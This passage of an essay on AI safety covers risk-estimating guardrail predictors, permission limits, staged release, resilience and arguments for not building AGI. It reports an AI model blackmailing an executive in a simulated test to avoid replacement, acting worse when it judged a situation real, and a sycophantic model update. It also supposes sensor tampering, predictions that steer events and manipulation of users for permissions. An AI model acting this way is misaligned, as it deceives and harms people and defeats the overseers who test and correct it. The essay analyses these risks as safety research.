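The true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates in this experiment, but in the real world it may be missing. Suppose Mill Street jams on 30% of mornings, but the only candidates put the figure at 1% and 5%. If it jams on six of 20 mornings, that result is about 8,800 times as likely under the 5% theory as under the 1% theory. The controller is then almost certain of a figure that is a sixth of the true risk. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the weight moves to whichever candidates are statistically closest to the truth, which may still be far from it.

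Someone checking the record might notice this mistake, since six or more jams in 20 mornings would occur only about once in 3,000 tries if 5% were right. A harm that never enters the data is much harder to notice. If no theory includes noise, all of them may predict the traffic very well, and consulting the most cautious one gives no warning about noise.

Even when harm is recorded, the data may not show which theory of harm is correct. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when a sensor reports it, and no data can distinguish the two while the sensor works. An AI system that relied on the second theory could tamper with the sensor and count the harm as prevented. With a small enough *α*, the method would keep both theories. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the system would have a reason to avoid tampering.

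### Scientist AI

The method needs trustworthy probabilities, and a predictor with its own goals might distort them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" trained to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One component would generate theories from data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that another AI system's proposed action would cause various harms, and block the action if the chance was too high.

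A predictor could also learn to influence events so that its predictions come true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes avoiding this through consequence-invariant training, which depends only on a fixed dataset and the starting weights of the theories. The predictor therefore doesn't learn from data it has changed, and nothing that happens after release can reward it for steering events.

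Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking what would happen in an imagined world where the Scientist AI has no influence. This removes a motive for manipulation, but it can make a forecast less useful. For example, the estimate of a six-minute saving on Mill Street was correct for a world where nobody acted on it. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose a second check, in which another copy of the system judges whether releasing a prediction would have unacceptable effects.

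The 2024 paper leaves open what happens when an agent learns to find loopholes in the risk estimates. A more capable agent may be better at proposing actions that only look safe. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes supplementing the predictor with other, partly independent controls. This seems sensible because a mistake in the predictor alone would then not be enough to let a harmful action through.

### Giving an AI system less to affect

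If an AI system can change only a small part of the environment, its controller needs to understand only that part. Bengio and colleagues write that developers can narrow a system by restricting its knowledge to one field, limiting the actions it can take, or letting it plan only a short way ahead.

Stix and colleagues similarly advise organisations that use AI to ask whether the setting is high-stakes, whether the task requires each tool, and what is the smallest set of permissions it needs. An assistant that handles customers' email might read messages and write drafts, but it doesn't need permission to delete the mailbox. Withholding that permission prevents even harmful deletions that nobody thought of, whereas a side-effect penalty works only if the AI system represents the effect in some way.

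Agents in the office-task tests made fewer unauthorised changes when records were not linked, which is some evidence that isolation helps. But people can undo a restriction. Stix and colleagues warn that future AI systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more tools or permissions.

A narrow task can also have wide effects, as the route app shows, so restrictions have to cover how many people act on an output as well as what it can contain.

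The main drawback is reduced usefulness. A DNA synthesis machine that makes only listed sequences cannot help a laboratory that has just designed a new protein, at least until the board has approved it. One critic of guaranteed safe AI asked its supporters to estimate what fraction of economically valuable work their approach could cover. Hatfield-Dodds thinks verified tools are worth building but could not compete with generally capable AI well enough to replace it.

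Omohundro replies that people don't need AI systems with goals of their own, because a system that accepts a formal statement of a problem and returns a solution with a proof would serve just as well for any problem people want solved. This may be true of chip design, but much of what people ask AI systems for, such as advice about a quarrel with a sister, has no formal statement. Ammann hopes instead that many narrow applications will add up to broad usefulness. They might, but someone would also have to check how they interact, because programs that are narrow and harmless alone can cause problems together, as the two booksellers' pricing programs did.

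Competitors may not accept this tradeoff. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to bring AI into higher-stakes settings with broader permissions. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. An ordinary malfunction could trigger that loss of control, so solving alignment would not remove the danger.

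### Releasing in stages and preparing to recover

Developers can also limit harm by releasing a new system to a small share of users first. Suppose it seriously harms one user in 100,000 and will eventually have 500 million users. Releasing it to everyone at once would harm about 5,000 people. Releasing it to 1% of them first would harm about 50, which may be enough for the developers to notice the problem and stop the release.

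Testing before release could in principle spare even those 50, but the record of such tests is mixed. OpenAI's tests did not stop the release of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. Two months later Anthropic published experiments in which its system Claude Opus 4, playing an office assistant in a simulated company, had the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of runs where its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and in under 7% where it treated the situation as a test. The runs were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so something else may have caused the difference. Still, the result suggests a system that recognises tests may behave worse outside them.

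The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 concluded that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It also found that AI systems had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Tests can also overstate risk. Harm appeared far more common in the benchmark built from tasks on which weaker coding agents had gone wrong than in the study of real coding sessions, although the two measured different things.

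Staged release therefore needs monitoring after release and a way to withdraw the system. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update quickly because it ran the system on its own computers. A developer that lets people download a system cannot do this, because nobody can recall the copies. ARIA originally hoped that the most dangerous AI would not become openly available, and it cites the failure of that hypothesis as a reason for changing its programme.

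Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should centre AI policy on resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with harm, including harm nobody predicted. Their argument starts from the limited information an AI system has about its own effects. When someone requests a persuasive email, the system usually lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the text may be the same for both. They would put more of the defence after the text leaves the system, for example in email filters and in browsers that warn about dangerous sites.

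This approach requires less foresight than the others. For example, a hospital that can work for a week without its computers is better prepared for an AI-assisted attack, a software bug or a flood.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most doubtful assumption is that AI will take decades to transform the economy, which would give institutions time to adapt. ChatGPT reached 500 million weekly users within two and a half years of its release, and ARIA changed its plans because AI improved faster than expected. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that chatting with an AI system is very different from letting one run a power station, where rules and habits change slowly. They may well be right about power stations, but harm can also spread through chatbots.

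Even a careful staged release cannot limit a harm that is discovered only after the last stage. Suppose each stage lasts a month and a harm takes two years to appear. A developer who moves from 1% to 10% to everyone will finish long before the first case, and all 5,000 people will already be affected. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators among the ways a control loop can fail. Longer stages help if someone can roughly estimate how long the harm might take to appear, which is difficult for a harm that nobody has thought of.

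Some effects also remain after people discover them. A developer can restore old software, but cannot bring back an extinct species or make a secret private again after thousands of people have read it. Stix and colleagues recommend emergency plans that are easy to carry out, along with close monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. Emergency plans help with a limited disaster, but only measures that work beforehand can protect against extinction.

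### Not building it

Landry and Ellen draw the firmest conclusion from this, that people should never build self-sustaining machinery. Petillo, explaining what their theory implies, puts the limit at AGI. He would ask people not to build what they don't understand, and to have others check any solution they think they have found, because they are probably fooling themselves. Better science could move the limit, but he intends it to be permanent. Yampolskiy said in 2024 that nobody should develop advanced AI without proof that people can control it.

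All of them put the burden of proof on developers. A developer knows most about its system, decides when to release it and profits from it, while many of those who bear the risk, like the residents of Mill Street, never chose to use it. These people would find it very hard to prove danger in advance, for the same reasons that developers find it hard to prove safety. If the public had to prove danger, uncertainty would favour release.

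Ammann points out that makers of aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices also already have to show that their products are safe enough. Bengio and colleagues add that when a risk is extremely severe and nobody knows how likely it is, the precautionary principle requires people to assess it carefully before taking it. They cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. These surveys measure opinion, but no one would license an aircraft if many aeronautical engineers thought it had that chance of a catastrophic failure.

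A burden of proof also needs a standard that someone could meet. Aviation regulators generally require catastrophic aircraft system failures to be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can support such a figure because they know much about how parts fail, but nobody knows how to derive a comparable figure for AGI. If the standard is absolute proof, as Yampolskiy's threshold of zero risk implies, the burden amounts to a ban.

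The usual reply is that forgoing a technology also has effects that no one can fully model. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations early. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that air pollution from the fossil fuels burned instead caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. A decision not to build AGI might likewise leave diseases uncured, or lead a less careful country to build it in secret.

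Whether delaying AGI would save lives overall depends on the size of these effects. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected eight million of the eight billion people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI would prevent more than about 13% of those deaths, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. Counting future generations would favour delay much more strongly.

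However, people who wait can usually build the technology later, while people who build it and lose control may be unable to recover. Waiting still does nothing for those who die in the meantime. This difference is a good argument for delay while researchers are learning something useful, and a weaker one for a permanent ban.

The benefits a ban would give up depend on where it draws the line. A ban on everything above a certain level of capability could rule out systems that might speed up medical research. Ellen's line would allow such systems as long as they still relied on people for their chips, power and repairs, so the German example counts much less against it. Her line might also be easier to enforce, because inspectors can find an automated chip factory more easily than they can measure a program's capabilities. But it would not address the risks from capable AI systems that still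 depend on people, and those systems will exist first.
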